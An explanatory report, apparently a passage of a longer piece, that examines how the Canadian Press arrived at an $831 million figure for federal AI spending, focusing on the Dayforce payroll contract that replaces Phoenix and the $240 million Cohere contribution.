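# The Canadian government's $800 million in AI spending since 2023

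## The May 2026 report and how Parliament obtained the data

On May 13, 2026, Anja Karadeglija of The Canadian Press reported that the federal government had spent more than $800 million on artificial intelligence technology since the start of 2023. The agency's total was roughly $831 million (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). It included a $350 million contract with Dayforce, which sells payroll and human-resources software, to replace the government's troubled Phoenix pay system. It also included $240 million for Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Together, these two items make up about 71% of the total.

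The news agency's reporters compiled the total themselves from answers that federal departments, agencies and Crown corporations (government-owned bodies that run at arm's length from ministers, such as CBC/Radio-Canada) had given to an opposition member of Parliament. Some institutions declined to answer or said they could not. The others answered the question as the MP had worded it, so the total covers only what he asked about.

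The MP is Jagsharan Singh Mahal. The website openparliament.ca, which republishes parliamentary records, lists him as the Conservative member for Edmonton Southeast, in Alberta. The Conservatives are the main opposition to Prime Minister Mark Carney's Liberal government.

Evan Solomon, Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, is the government's public face on AI spending. He still held the post in September 2026, when he launched a program of free AI courses (Friesen, 2026, *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*). The two big agreements belong to different departments. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the government's central buyer, has the Dayforce contract. The Cohere money comes from the industry department, which The Canadian Press calls Innovation Canada and parliamentary papers call the Department of Industry.

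A spokesperson for Solomon's office told The Canadian Press that the number was not "one single total for government purchases of AI tools", because it combined AI-enabled tools and cloud services that departments use, larger digital projects in which AI "may be one component", and programs that support Canadian AI companies and computing capacity. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson did not dispute the arithmetic. The two largest items, a payroll system and support for a company, are consistent with the spokesperson's point, since most people would not think of either as a government department buying an AI tool.

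### How a written question works

MPs can question ministers aloud in the House of Commons, the elected chamber, but they use written questions to get details that a minister couldn't give from memory, such as a list of several hundred contracts. An MP submits the question to the House's staff, who number it and print it in the Notice Paper, the list of items that members intend to bring forward. It then moves to the Order Paper, the House's official agenda, and stays there until the government answers it, the MP withdraws it, or the House turns it into an order for a document. Each MP may have up to four written questions on the Order Paper at once.

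The House's rules set no general deadline for answering an MP's question, but the MP can request an answer within 45 days, and most do. A small raised "2" after the question's number marks the request. In plain-text copies the "2" runs into the number, so Mahal's question, Q-937, appears as "Q-9372". If the government misses the deadline, its failure to respond is automatically referred to a committee of MPs.

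When a question covers the whole government, the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, sends it to the many institutions concerned and coordinates the work. Officials at each institution draft a reply, and a minister or a parliamentary secretary (an MP who assists a minister) signs it. The Speaker, who presides over the House, does not judge whether a reply is complete or accurate, so an institution can satisfy the procedure by replying that it does not track the information.

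Short answers appear in the printed debates. For long answers, the House makes the question an "order for return", and the government tables a document instead. The debates then show only the question and the words "(Return tabled)", as in an example on openparliament.ca. The answer becomes a sessional paper, a numbered document in the House's records.

The House also keeps a public database of written questions. Its entry for a question about advertising contracts, the House of Commons' *Q-973* (2026), lists the MP's name, the dates of the question (March 19, 2026) and the answer (May 6), and the number of federal institutions that responded (31). According to a note on the page, "the relevant federal institutions" provide the responses. Each institution therefore interprets the question itself and relies on its own record-keeping, and anyone who wants a government-wide total has to add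 up the responses.

### Question Q-937

On March 9, 2026, Mahal gave notice of three questions about AI. The House of Commons' *Order Paper and Notice Paper* (2026) printed them the next day, each with a request for an answer within 45 days.

Q-935 concerned every agreement between the government and Cohere since January 1, 2024. Mahal asked which departments had tested or used Cohere's products, what privacy, security and conflict-of-interest reviews they had done, and whether anyone had compared the company with its competitors. Q-936 covered the government's procurement and use of AI systems since January 1, 2023, mainly whether data must stay in Canada, whether suppliers may reuse it, and which departments had permission to use foreign-controlled services.

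Q-937 is the broadest of the three and the one that matches the newspaper account. The Canadian Press quoted its list of arrangements almost word for word and described a request to departments, agencies and Crown corporations. Mahal named Crown corporations only in Q-937. He asked there about contracts and subscriptions, and also about "pilot projects, memoranda of understanding, task authorizations, statements of work, licences or other arrangements" to do with AI technologies, generative AI included, that the government had entered into since January 1, 2023. He wanted the following, institution by institution:

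- **(a)** For each arrangement, the supplier, the date of signature, the start and end dates, the "total current value", the "original value", a description, the file number, and whether it was still active. Mahal also asked how the institution had chosen the supplier: by competition, without one, or through a standing offer or supply arrangement, which are terms the government has settled with suppliers in advance.
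- **(b)** The particular AI systems, models or services that the institution had bought, licensed, tested or evaluated.
- **(c)** The intended use, for instance serving the public, drafting and summarizing inside the office, detecting fraud, running a call centre or chatbot, or helping officials sort cases and make decisions.
- **(d)** Any assessment of privacy, security, legal or algorithmic effects that came before testing or deployment.
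- **(e)** Whether government data had gone into another party's model or system and, if so, what classes of data.

If every institution answered parts (b) to (e) fully, the responses would give a fairly complete account of federal AI use. The $831 million figure is based on part (a), mostly on one or two of its fields.

Mahal asked for arrangements "related to" artificial intelligence without defining it, so each institution had to decide how much AI a project needed before it counted toward the total. The types of arrangement he listed can also overlap. A task authorization is an order for specific work under an existing contract, so its value may already be included in the value of that contract. Mahal did not list grants or contributions, the two main forms of federal financial support, though he named both in his question about Cohere. The $240 million for Cohere fits Q-937 only under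 "other arrangements".

The printed question has a start date of January 1, 2023, but no end date. The news story gives the end of the period as March 9, 2026, which is the day Mahal filed the question. The English text covers arrangements the government entered into since January 1, 2023, while the French covers those "en vigueur depuis" (in force since) that date. An official working from the French could reasonably have listed a contract signed in 2022.

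On April 24, 2026, Kevin Lamoureux, parliamentary secretary to the government's leader in the House, presented the answers to all nine questions that MPs had filed on March 9, according to the House of Commons' *Journals* (2026), the official record of the House's decisions. The answer to Q-937 is Sessional Paper No. 8555-451-937, titled "Government arrangements related to artificial intelligence". The government presented it on the last day allowed, 45 days after the question appeared in print. The Canadian Press published its total 19 days later.

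### Contracts, contributions and money paid

The word "spent" covers several kinds of transaction, and the two largest items in the total are of different kinds.

The Dayforce agreement is a purchase contract, in which the government pays a supplier for something it will use itself, in this case a system to pay its employees. The Cohere agreement is a contribution, in which the government gives a recipient money for an agreed project, under conditions, and receives no goods or services in return. It hopes for a public benefit such as jobs, research or a stronger domestic industry. Some contributions must be repaid, either unconditionally or only if certain conditions are met. A grant is similar to a contribution but has fewer conditions on how the recipient uses and accounts for the money.

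News reports often don't distinguish contracts from contributions. Global News' *Ottawa spent more than $800M on AI contracts over 3 years* used "contracts" for all the spending in its headline, but its text, like the full Canadian Press story, called the Cohere money an "investment". In ordinary business usage, an investor gets a share of the company or a claim on its profits, but a contribution need not give the government either.

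Contract value and money paid are also different amounts. A contract's value is the most the government expects it to cost over its whole life. Suppose a department signs a five-year contract worth $10 million in January 2026 and has paid $500,000 by March. A correct answer to Q-937 lists $10 million. If the department adds $2 million of work the following year, the original value stays at $10 million and the current value rises to $12 million, regardless of how much the department has paid by then. The difference between value and payments hardly matters for a one-year software subscription, but it can be most of the contract's value for a payroll system that the government will build and run over many years.

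Mahal requested the current and original values but not the amount the government had paid, which other MPs have requested. A written question of November 2023, reproduced by openparliament.ca (2023), also covered purchases from AI suppliers and sought the "amount paid by the department or agency". In the House of Commons' public database, *Questions and responses*, an April 2026 question about federal funding for a Saskatoon organization, Prairie Harm Reduction, separates the approved value of an agreement, the amount committed for the year and the amount paid in that year. Had Mahal asked for the amount paid in Q-937, the answers could have shown what Ottawa had spent. Instead, they show the value of the agreements it had signed, which, while the big contracts are still running, is probably more than it has spent.

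Governments announce money in budgets, speeches and news releases, often months before any recipient has an agreement, and some of it may never be paid out. MPs of all parties use written questions to check. The House of Commons' *Questions* (2026) lists those still open on May 8, including one from the Conservative MP Connie Cody. She cited a 2024 news release in which the government said it had invested close to $800 million in managing wildfires (the similarity to the AI figure is a coincidence) and asked how much of it had been delivered. Mahal asked instead about arrangements that the government had entered into, so the answers exclude promises with no agreement behind them.

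In late October 2026, Carney promised that the federal government would put as much as $1.6 billion into Cohere during its latest round of fundraising. The $831 million includes none of this money because the announcement came more than seven months after Mahal filed his question. The investment is separate from the $240 million contribution and, at its maximum, would be more than six times as large. *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reported on November 2 that the opposition wanted the government to release the terms and explain why it needed to invest at all.

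## How the $831 million was added up

The government published the institutions' answers but no total. The Canadian Press story, which the Saskatchewan radio station CJME carried in full, gives the total, the period and some of the difficulties, but not the calculation. Readers therefore have to infer several of the steps from Mahal's question and the reporters' account of the replies.

### From hundreds of entries to one sum

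Anyone can try to reproduce the total, because the House of Commons posts government responses to written questions on its website. It posts them "without modification" and takes no responsibility for their content or format, so the reporters had to reconcile any differences in layout, currency or wording between institutions.

Agreements are counted by the date they were signed, over a period of a little over three years and two months ending on March 9, 2026. A five-year contract signed in February 2026 is counted at its full value, while a similar one signed in December 2022 is left out unless an official followed the French wording of the question. The $831 million averages about $260 million a year over the period, but this is not an annual rate of spending because some of the agreements, including the payroll contract, run well past March 2026.

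The compiler then has to decide what counts as one entry. A free pilot project adds an entry but no money, and so do many memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of what two parties intend to do together. Some spending could also be counted twice, because task authorizations overlap with their parent contracts. Public Services and Procurement Canada also buys on behalf of other departments, so the buyer and the user could both report the same purchase. Readers can spot these duplicates where institutions supplied the file or contract numbers that Mahal requested.

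Adding up either the original or the current contract values gives a usable total, but adding both would count most contracts twice. The reporters did not specify which values they used. The choice affects only amended contracts.

The answers contained hundreds of entries, some as small as a ChatGPT subscription for a few hundred dollars. Some amounts were in US dollars, and some were monthly subscription prices. The Canadian Press mentioned both issues but didn't give the exchange rates or subscription lengths it used.

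To see how much those choices matter, suppose a department reports a three-year subscription to an AI writing assistant, starting on July 1, 2024, at US$2,000 a month. The table converts the price to Canadian dollars at two assumed exchange rates, C$1.35 and C$1.45 per US dollar.

| What the compiler counts | In US dollars | In Canadian dollars at 1.35 | In Canadian dollars at 1.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
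| One monthly payment | 2,000 | 2,700 | 2,900 |
| The 21 payments due by March 9, 2026 | 42,000 | 56,700 | 60,900 |
| All 36 payments in the term | 72,000 | 97,200 | 104,400 |

The exchange rate changes the entry by about 7%, while the duration changes it by a factor of up to 36. The middle row is closest to what the department has spent, and the bottom row is the contract value that Mahal requested. If the subscription had no end date, the compiler would have to guess one.

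The exchange rate has little effect on the total. The two largest items are in Canadian dollars, so conversion affects only the other $241 million. If a tenth of that came from US-dollar entries, using a rate of 1.45 Canadian dollars per US dollar instead of 1.35 would add less than $2 million.

### The total without its largest items

The $350 million Dayforce contract is 42% of the total, and the $240 million Cohere contribution is 29%. Everything else comes to about $241 million, also 29%. All three amounts are rounded, so the last one could be off by a million dollars or more.

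| What is included | Total ($ million) | Share of the full total |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 831 | 100% |
| Everything except Dayforce | 481 | 58% |
| Everything except Cohere | 591 | 71% |
| Everything except Dayforce and Cohere | 241 | 29% |

Cohere makes up half of the total if the payroll contract is excluded, and the payroll contract makes up 59% if Cohere is excluded instead. The total reflects a large number of agreements only when both are removed. National Defence then becomes the biggest reporting institution, with $83.7 million, or about 35% of the remainder.

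The department reported 104 contracts, more than any other institution, and they average about $800,000. The Dayforce contract is worth as much as about 430 contracts of that size. A reporter could misread dozens of small subscriptions without changing the headline. Removing everything the Canada Revenue Agency reported, $29.9 million, would still leave just over $801 million. The total depends far more on whether the two large agreements are counted, and at what value, than on the accuracy of the other entries.

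### Where the sum can go wrong

People in government use the term AI loosely, and Mahal did not define it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency observed in *Adoption of AI in the public sector* that "AI" is often used interchangeably for several technologies. These include machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, and robotic process automation, in which software repeats fixed clerical steps such as copying figures from one form to another. Two Canadian departments with the same form-copying software could answer Q-937 differently, one listing the contract and the other omitting it, and both could defend their answers.

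More than half of the spending the Canada Revenue Agency reported was a $17.5 million contract with Sailpoint Technologies for software that uses machine learning for tasks such as automatically flagging "high-risk users". Another agency might have regarded the same software as ordinary computer security and not reported it.

The wording of a question can also change which contracts are counted. In the 2023 question on openparliament.ca, an MP asked whether departments bought services from "an entity that provides artificial intelligence or automated decision-making services". Read literally, that covers anything a department buys from such a company, including ordinary word-processing licences from Microsoft, which also sells an AI assistant called Copilot. In Q-937, Mahal asked about arrangements "related to" AI, so the supplier's other products don't matter. In Q-936, his question about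 data and foreign-controlled services, he asked for the supplier and value of each contract "related to the use of artificial intelligence systems", from the same start date. If an institution answered both of his questions, comparing its two lists would show roughly how much the wording affects the total.

A second problem arises when AI is only part of what a contract pays for. Mahal asked for the total value of each arrangement, not how much of it was for AI. A $10 million records system with a $500,000 AI search feature would therefore count as $10 million. The total can also leave out AI spending. If a supplier adds AI features to software that a department already uses, the official answering the question may not think to list that software.

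For most entries the effect on the total is small, but for the payroll contract it can be very large. If *p* is the share of the Dayforce contract that pays for AI, the total in millions of dollars is

481 + 350 × *p*.

At *p* = 1, the total is the published $831 million. It falls to $656 million if half of the contract is for AI, and to $516 million if a tenth is. Each ten percentage points changes the total by $35 million, more than the Canada Revenue Agency's whole contribution. The Cohere agreement does not have this problem, since Cohere is an AI company, but it is unclear whether support for a company should be added to purchases.

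The total also uses contract values as a measure of spending, and correcting this properly would require the amounts paid. Mahal requested start and end dates, so a reader could make a rough correction by spreading each contract evenly over its term and counting only the part before March 9, 2026. A $6 million contract that began in March 2025 and runs for five years would then count for about $1.2 million. This method works reasonably well for subscriptions but badly for a large system that a supplier has to build first, because payments for such a system often depend on finishing particular stages of the work.

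Counting whole contracts at their lifetime values makes the figure too high as a measure of what Ottawa has spent on AI so far, while missing answers and unlisted AI features make it too low. The Canadian Press concluded that total spending must be higher than the amount in the government's response because some institutions did not comply. Leaving aside any duplicates, that is a safe conclusion about the value of agreements, but not about money paid, because the unpaid part of the payroll contract could be larger than everything the missing institutions spent.

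### The minister's office's objection

Solomon's office objected to the figure, telling The Canadian Press that it combines three different kinds of spending: tools and cloud services that departments use, modernization projects that include some AI, and programs to support innovation, Canadian AI companies and compute (the chips and data centres that AI models run on).

The objection applies to the two largest items, since the Cohere contribution counts as support for companies and the Dayforce contract as a modernization project. Purchases of AI tools in the ordinary sense therefore make up at most about $241 million of the total.

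Tools for departments' own use also account for at least about $60 million. The Canadian Press gave amounts for several smaller deals that clearly belong in this category, including $12.1 million for Microsoft's Copilot at the Bank of Canada, the Sailpoint contract, and an AI tool for reading veterans' medical records, which took up nearly all of the $25.1 million that Veterans Affairs reported. A $6.3 million mapping contract at National Defence and $1.27 million for fisheries monitoring bring the total to roughly $62 million. Solomon's office could have narrowed the wide range between $62 million and $241 million by giving an amount for each of its categories, but the published statement contains no amounts.

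The office was also answering a claim that the reporters had not quite made. Karadeglija wrote that Ottawa had spent the money "on artificial intelligence technology", and she named the payroll contract and the Cohere deal in her second sentence. CFJC Today's headline, *Federal government spent more than $800M on AI agreements over 3 years* (2026), used "agreements", which can cover both contracts and contributions. The Global News headline used "contracts", which is closer to the reading that worried Solomon's office, and the outlet's shorter version of the story left out the office's statement. Anyone who read only that version would have learned that two deals dominated the total, but not that the government objected to adding them together.

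The office did not object to the timing. It described the total as combining "very different categories of spending", and so accepted the word "spending" for agreements that the government had not yet fully paid. Including unpaid amounts is arguably a more serious weakness than mixing categories, because a reader can separate the categories with two subtractions, but nobody can work out from the published total how much the government had paid.

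The office also did not explain why the payroll contract was in the answers. Public Services and Procurement Canada reported it in reply to a question about AI, so officials there evidently considered it related to AI. Mahal's wording was broad, and they may have preferred to disclose too much than too little. Even so, the contract, the largest item in the total, is there because a federal department listed it, not because reporters went looking for a big number.

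The government itself sometimes uses a single large figure for AI. ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025) contains the industry department's briefing notes for Solomon's appearance before MPs that December. In a key message on AI research, the department put the government's investment since 2017 at $3 billion. That figure covers investment, so it does not contradict what Solomon's office later told The Canadian Press about purchases. But the $3 billion may include the $240 million Cohere contribution, and if it does, adding the $3 billion to the $831 million would count that contribution twice.

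## The $350 million payroll contract with Dayforce

The largest contract in the $800 million total is for a payroll and human-resources system to replace Phoenix, which has paid federal employees since 2016, often incorrectly. The government began looking for a replacement in 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out. Most of the functions officials have publicly requested for the new software are conventional payroll tasks.

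### What went wrong with Phoenix

In 2009, the government set out to replace its 40-year-old pay system with commercial software and to move pay work from individual departments to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. As the Office of the Auditor General of Canada reported in *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026), the move eliminated about 1,200 pay-advisor positions in 46 departments and agencies. The new centre had 550 positions, 460 of them for advisors. When the new pay system, Phoenix, started up in 2016, some employees received too little, some too much and some nothing. By July 2018, pay problems had affected close to 80% of the government's 290,000 public servants.

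The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* summarizes a review of the failure by the consulting firm Goss Gilroy, which found that the project's managers had underestimated the complexity of federal pay, cut staff too early and launched before the technology or the departments were ready. Phoenix also depended on data from more than 30 human-resources systems, which recorded dates in different formats. Arianne Reza, the deputy minister (top official) of Public Services and Procurement Canada, told MPs that inconsistent start dates caused many of the errors, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2026). New employees must now start on a Thursday.

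On September 30, 2025, the pay centre had 233,653 overdue transactions, or changes to employees' pay that it had not processed in time. These affected 133,619 employees. About two-thirds of the transactions were more than a year old. In early 2023, the department had set a target of clearing all transactions that old by March 2026. It missed the target, with 92,000 remaining on March 25, 2026, according to briefing notes in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026).

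The department says pay accuracy in 2025 was about 98.4%, while the auditors reported that 29% of employees had an error in their basic pay or acting pay (pay for temporarily doing a higher-level job) in 2024–25. The two figures can be reconciled, because if 98.4% of paycheques are right and errors fall at random, about a third of employees will get at least one wrong paycheque in a year of 26.

The auditors concluded that officials were managing the replacement project in a way that could deliver accurate pay and value for money, but they criticized the slow progress in simplifying pay rules, the gaps in the cost estimate and the backlog. Errors left in the backlog could carry over into the new system.

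### How the government chose Dayforce

Public Services and Procurement Canada opened the competition on August 24, 2018, and pre-qualified SAP, Workday and Ceridian, which is now called Dayforce. All three offered software as a service, which customers pay to use while the supplier runs it on remote servers. The Government of Canada's *Human Capital Management Feasibility Report* describes two rounds of testing after the government picked Dayforce in 2021. The first found 90 gaps between the product and federal needs. Planned product updates or changes to the government's own procedures could close 72 of them, while the other 18 came from rules specific to the government.

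In the second round, in 2024–25, officials scored the quality of the results at 84.6% overall. They scored the government's ability to operate the system once it was running at 74.9%, which they labelled "insufficient". They recommended going ahead but warned that the results did not mean the government was ready to switch. In June 2025, Joël Lightbound, the minister responsible for procurement, announced the final build and testing phase.

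Public Services and Procurement Canada's contract notice, *Amend 026*, gives the value as $350,626,753.13 and the term as ten years, from June 20, 2019, to June 19, 2029. Sébastien Lemire, a Bloc Québécois MP, told the committee that the contract was originally worth $57 million and that the government could extend it to 20 years. Reza replied that the additions had been planned from the start. The notice also describes the contract as based on task authorizations, so the department's answer could count some of the same work twice.

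It is unclear why the total includes this contract, which began before the period in Mahal's question starts on January 1, 2023. The notice gives 2019 as the start of the term, while the Government of Canada's *Next Generation Human Resources and Pay Final Findings Report* dates the contract to test Dayforce to September 2021. An official could have excluded the contract under a strict reading of the question's English version, but the French version gives more reason to include it. The department also amended the contract on March 31, 2025, and may have treated the amendment as a new arrangement.

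The existing system pays an average of 431,000 current and former employees every two weeks. In 2024, it made about 13.4 million payments worth $40.1 billion, according to the Government of Canada (2025). Dayforce has to replace this system and take over the work of the separate human-resources systems. Jacqueline Bogden, the government's chief human resources officer, told the committee that officials had identified about 6,500 requirements, such as pay rules in collective agreements, and that Dayforce could meet about 5,000 of them without changes.

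For the rest, the government can simplify a rule or have Dayforce build something to handle it. The company is building nine "cloud extensions", add-on programs for unusual federal requirements such as acting pay and retroactive pay. The auditors examined three extensions, which officials expected to cost almost $4 million a year. The unions must agree to many of the simpler rules. One current rule, for example, requires employees to work ten days to qualify for certain allowances, and pay centre staff calculate this by hand for each person. The government had proposed a change but had no agreement by the end of September 2025. In May 2026, Bogden said the government would raise the issue in the current round of bargaining.

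### Progress and the cost of the wider project

Dayforce has not yet replaced Phoenix anywhere in the government. The build was 51% complete at the end of 2025, according to the Government of Canada's strategy website. Testing with real employee data began in June 2026. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, a small regulator, is due to switch first, followed by Public Services and Procurement Canada and Shared Services Canada, which runs the government's computer networks. The three have about 30,000 employees, and the department aims to move them all in 2027. Before each switch, officials plan to calculate employees' pay in both systems and compare the results.

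In January 2026 the department brought forward the date for moving the last organizations, from 2034 to March 31, 2031, to spend less time running two systems. The auditors warned that this leaves less time to test, clear the backlog and train people. Reza told MPs that the department would extend the transition if the risks proved too high.

Public Services and Procurement Canada has paid most of the contract's value. Its *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, a set of answers to employees updated in August 2026, puts spending at $297 million of the $350 million, or 85%. The department had paid Dayforce $151 million by March 31, 2025. The Canadian Press total runs to March 9, 2026, between those two dates, and counts the full $350 million. It therefore overstates the money paid on this contract by that date by $53 million to $199 million, or by more if payments made before 2023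 don't count. With 85% of the money spent and the first organization yet to move off Phoenix, another increase in the contract's value seems likely.

The $350 million contract is about 8% of the estimated cost of replacing Phoenix. In March 2025, Public Services and Procurement Canada made a preliminary estimate of about $4.2 billion for the whole project, excluding what departments and agencies will spend to make the switch. So far the government has approved $565.9 million for two years of configuration and testing. Global News reported that, according to Lightbound, the government had also invested $280 million between 2018 and 2023.

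The final cost is not yet known. To get more than the $565.9 million, the department must give detailed estimates to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees government spending, by December 2026. However, in its reply to the audit, the department scheduled a draft cost assessment for the first three months of 2027. At the May 2026 hearing, Reza said she did not have a final cost. She described the $4.2 billion as money already spent on Phoenix, but her department's briefing notes for that day give it as a preliminary estimate for the replacement. She promised the committee a more precise answer in writing.

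When Treasury Board recommended ending public reporting of Phoenix's costs, the Public Service Alliance of Canada replied in *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix* that the government "shouldn't close the books while workers are still living with the consequences". Those costs also matter for judging Dayforce, which officials expect to make pay processing cheaper. The auditors found that the department had no plans to measure whether it would. The department has since agreed to do so, and expects results for the first three organizations between April and June 2028.

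### Following a promotion through the system

Suppose an employee earning $70,000 is promoted to a job with salary steps of $71,000, $74,000 and $77,000, and the pay rule requires a raise of at least $3,000 on promotion. (The amounts and the rule are invented, and real agreements have more conditions.) The new salary is $74,000, the lowest step that satisfies the rule, and each paycheque rises by about $154 before deductions. If the government processes the raise ten pay periods late, it owes the employee about $1,540.

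None of this arithmetic needs AI. Payroll software applies a written rule to the employee's data, so it should get the same answer every time, and an auditor can repeat the calculation. An AI model that estimated the salary from past promotions would be harder to check and would have no advantage over the rule.

AI has more possible uses in the steps around the calculation than in the calculation itself. The first two columns of the table follow the auditors' account of how the pay centre processes a pay change today. The third lists possible uses of AI, most of which the government has not said it plans.

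| Step | What happens today | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The employee or manager sends a form and supporting documents to the pay centre by mail, email or fax | Reading the documents and filling in the fields |
| Department's entry | The department records the promotion in its own human-resources system, which sends the data to Phoenix | Spotting a start date or job level that doesn't match the file |
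| Advisor's work | An advisor at the pay centre processes the request and enters more data | Collecting the relevant information and suggesting how to close the case |
| Calculation | Phoenix works out the new pay | None needed, because the rules are fixed |
| Approval | The department reviews the pay and authorizes its release | Flagging unusual amounts for a person to check |
| Payment | The employee receives the new paycheque | Answering questions about the change |

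The auditors attributed roughly two-thirds of the pay errors they examined to mistakes in data entry and one-third to delays, so better tools would help most in the early steps. AI isn't the only way to improve those steps. Dayforce combines human resources and pay in one system, which should reduce the need for staff to enter the same information twice, and an ordinary validation rule can reject an impossible date.

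The government does use AI in the advisor's step, through the Artificial Intelligence Virtual Assistant (AIVA), a tool separate from Dayforce. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for backlog reduction*, Public Services and Procurement Canada's assessment of the prototype's risks, describes an assistant that gives advisors advice and information to help them close old cases, starting with acting-pay cases more than a year old. An advisor must review and approve each case.

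Officials also planned to use AI to build automation for 160,000 cases between April 2025 and June 2026, and had reached 9% of that target at the end of 2025. They listed this work under current operations, separately from the Dayforce build. AIVA also has its own workstream in the feasibility report, separate from the one for configuring Dayforce. When employees asked how confident the government was about using AI for pay, the department published an answer that covered AIVA but did not mention Dayforce.

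Dayforce does sell AI. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Dayforce deepens alliance with Deloitte on payroll tools* that the company now calls its product the "Agentic HCM Platform". HCM stands for human capital management, and "agentic" is the industry's word for AI that carries out tasks with some independence. In October 2026, Dayforce (2026) announced a deal to buy Ribbon AI, whose software interviews job candidates by voice and assesses them from the transcripts. This software plays no part in calculating pay, and Dayforce did not say in the announcement whether the Canadian government will use it.

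### Whether the contract counts as AI spending

The best argument for counting the contract is that the government's own June 2025 news release called Dayforce a "single AI-powered people platform". The phrase appears both in the department's list of facts and in a quotation from the company's chief executive. Given Mahal's broad wording, the department would have had trouble explaining why it left out a product it had publicly described this way. Suppliers can also add AI features to software as a service through routine updates, so a system that the government chose for its payroll rules in 2021 could be doing quite different things by 2029. MPs who want to know where AI might handle employees' personal data have good reason to want such a contract on the list.

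But the contract is a poor measure of spending on AI, even if it belongs on a list of contracts that involve AI. The official notice classifies the purchase as computer services and does not mention AI. The requirements officials described to MPs concern collective agreements, rates of pay and standard procedures. In her opening remarks, Reza mentioned AI only as a support for the existing pay operation. The phrase "AI-powered" describes the platform as a whole, and the news release names no AI function that federal employees will use.

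The Canadian Press story, as carried by CJME, does not quote what the department told Parliament about the contract.

Nobody can calculate the AI share exactly without a breakdown. The public evidence suggests it is small, because the work officials describe is mainly configuring pay rules, moving data, connecting systems and testing. Unless the department shows otherwise, the $350 million is better treated as the price of a payroll system with some AI features.

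## The $240 million contribution to Cohere

The $240 million contribution to Cohere is the second-largest item in the May 2026 total. The main questions about it are how much the government has paid so far, how much Cohere must repay, and where the money goes, rather than how much of it is for AI. The public grant record doesn't include either amount, and Cohere planned to spend the money with an American company.

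### What Cohere sells

Former Google researchers founded Cohere in 2019, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*. Unlike OpenAI and Google, the company sells its models only to organizations. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* lists the Royal Bank of Canada as a customer of North, Cohere's AI workspace platform.

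Cohere markets its models to customers who handle confidential data and want to run AI on their own computers. It says the models need less processing power than competing ones. Its Command A model runs on two Nvidia chips, according to *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere's tech for its internal AI assistant* (Hemmadi, 2026), an article in The Logic, a Canadian business news site.

Cohere was already one of Canada's most valuable startups when the government offered it $240 million. In the summer of 2024 it raised US$500 million at a valuation of US$5.5 billion. Its backers included Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco, as well as two federal Crown corporations: PSP Investments, which invests public servants' pension money, and Export Development Canada, which finances exporters.

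### From an announcement to an agreement

On December 6, 2024, Chrystia Freeland, then the finance minister, announced up to $240 million for Cohere. The money was meant to help the company raise enough private capital to persuade its partners to build a multibillion-dollar AI data centre in Canada, according to the Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024). The centre was due to open in 2025. The funding came from the AI Compute Challenge, a program of up to $700 million within the government's $2 billion compute strategy.

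Negotiations took another three months. The agreement took effect on March 10, 2025, and Anita Anand, then the innovation minister, announced it ten days later. By then the government was describing a $725 million project (Government of Canada, 2025), so the federal share is at most 33%. Cohere and its other backers must provide the remaining $485 million.

On the day of Anand's announcement, *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere's $725M Canadian AI compute plan* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that the project would buy compute at a data centre that CoreWeave, a cloud company from New Jersey, was building. Cohere is the "anchor tenant", a customer whose large early commitment helps to justify construction. CoreWeave builds and runs the facility and Cohere pays to use it, so the federal money supports construction only indirectly, although some headlines, including BetaKit's, described it as backing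 to build a data centre.

The project's costs may include more than compute, since its official title also mentions an "annotator workforce", or people who label and rate text so a model can learn from it. The government's announcements do not break down the $725 million, so the amount for CoreWeave is unknown.

### The terms in the grant record

The federal database of grants and contributions has an entry for the agreement, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure*. (This is the industry department's full name.) The main fields are:

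| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Cohere Inc., Toronto, a for-profit organization |
| Agreement value | $240,000,000.00 |
| Dates | March 10, 2025, to April 30, 2049 |
| Type | Contribution |
| Additional information | "This is a partially conditionally repayable contribution" |
| Program | Strategic Innovation Fund, Stream 2 (growth) |
| Expected result | A data-centre provider invests, with Cohere as its anchor customer |

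The Strategic Innovation Fund, now called the Strategic Response Fund, is the government's main program for supporting large industrial projects. Officials entered Cohere in the database under an industry code for miscellaneous manufacturing, so a search for software companies by code would miss it.

The record lists $240 million, but ministers always promised "up to" that amount, so The Canadian Press counted the maximum. Its count ran to March 9, 2026, when the agreement was one day short of a year old. The record has no field for payments, so Cohere could have received much of the money by then, if it had begun paying CoreWeave in 2025, or very little.

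The phrase "partially conditionally repayable" most naturally means that Cohere can keep part of the money whatever happens and must repay the rest only if certain conditions are met. The record doesn't include the size of either part, the conditions, or the reason the agreement lasts 24 years. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so most of that time is probably for repayment and reporting rather than for buying compute.

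As a hypothetical example of such terms, suppose that half of the contribution, $120 million, is conditionally repayable, and that each year Cohere must pay the government 1% of its revenue above $500 million until it has repaid that half. If its revenue stayed below $500 million until 2035 and was $1.5 billion a year from then on, Cohere would pay $10 million a year from 2035 and finish in 2046, within the term of the agreement. Because money received later is worth less, those payments would be worth about $76 million in 2025, at a discount rate of 3% a year, and the contribution would have cost the government about $164 million. If revenue never passed $500 million, it would have cost the full $240 million.

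The government could have used other kinds of agreement to give Cohere the same amount:

| Kind of agreement | What the government gets | If Cohere does very well | If Cohere fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partially conditionally repayable contribution | Cohere's commitment to carry out the project | It recovers the repayable part | It probably recovers little or nothing |
| Shares | Part-ownership of the company | Its shares rise in value | Its shares lose most or all of their value |
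| Loan | A right to repayment, usually with interest | It recovers the loan and interest, but no more | It claims what it can alongside other creditors |
| Purchase | Goods or services for its own use | It gains nothing extra | It keeps whatever Cohere has already delivered |

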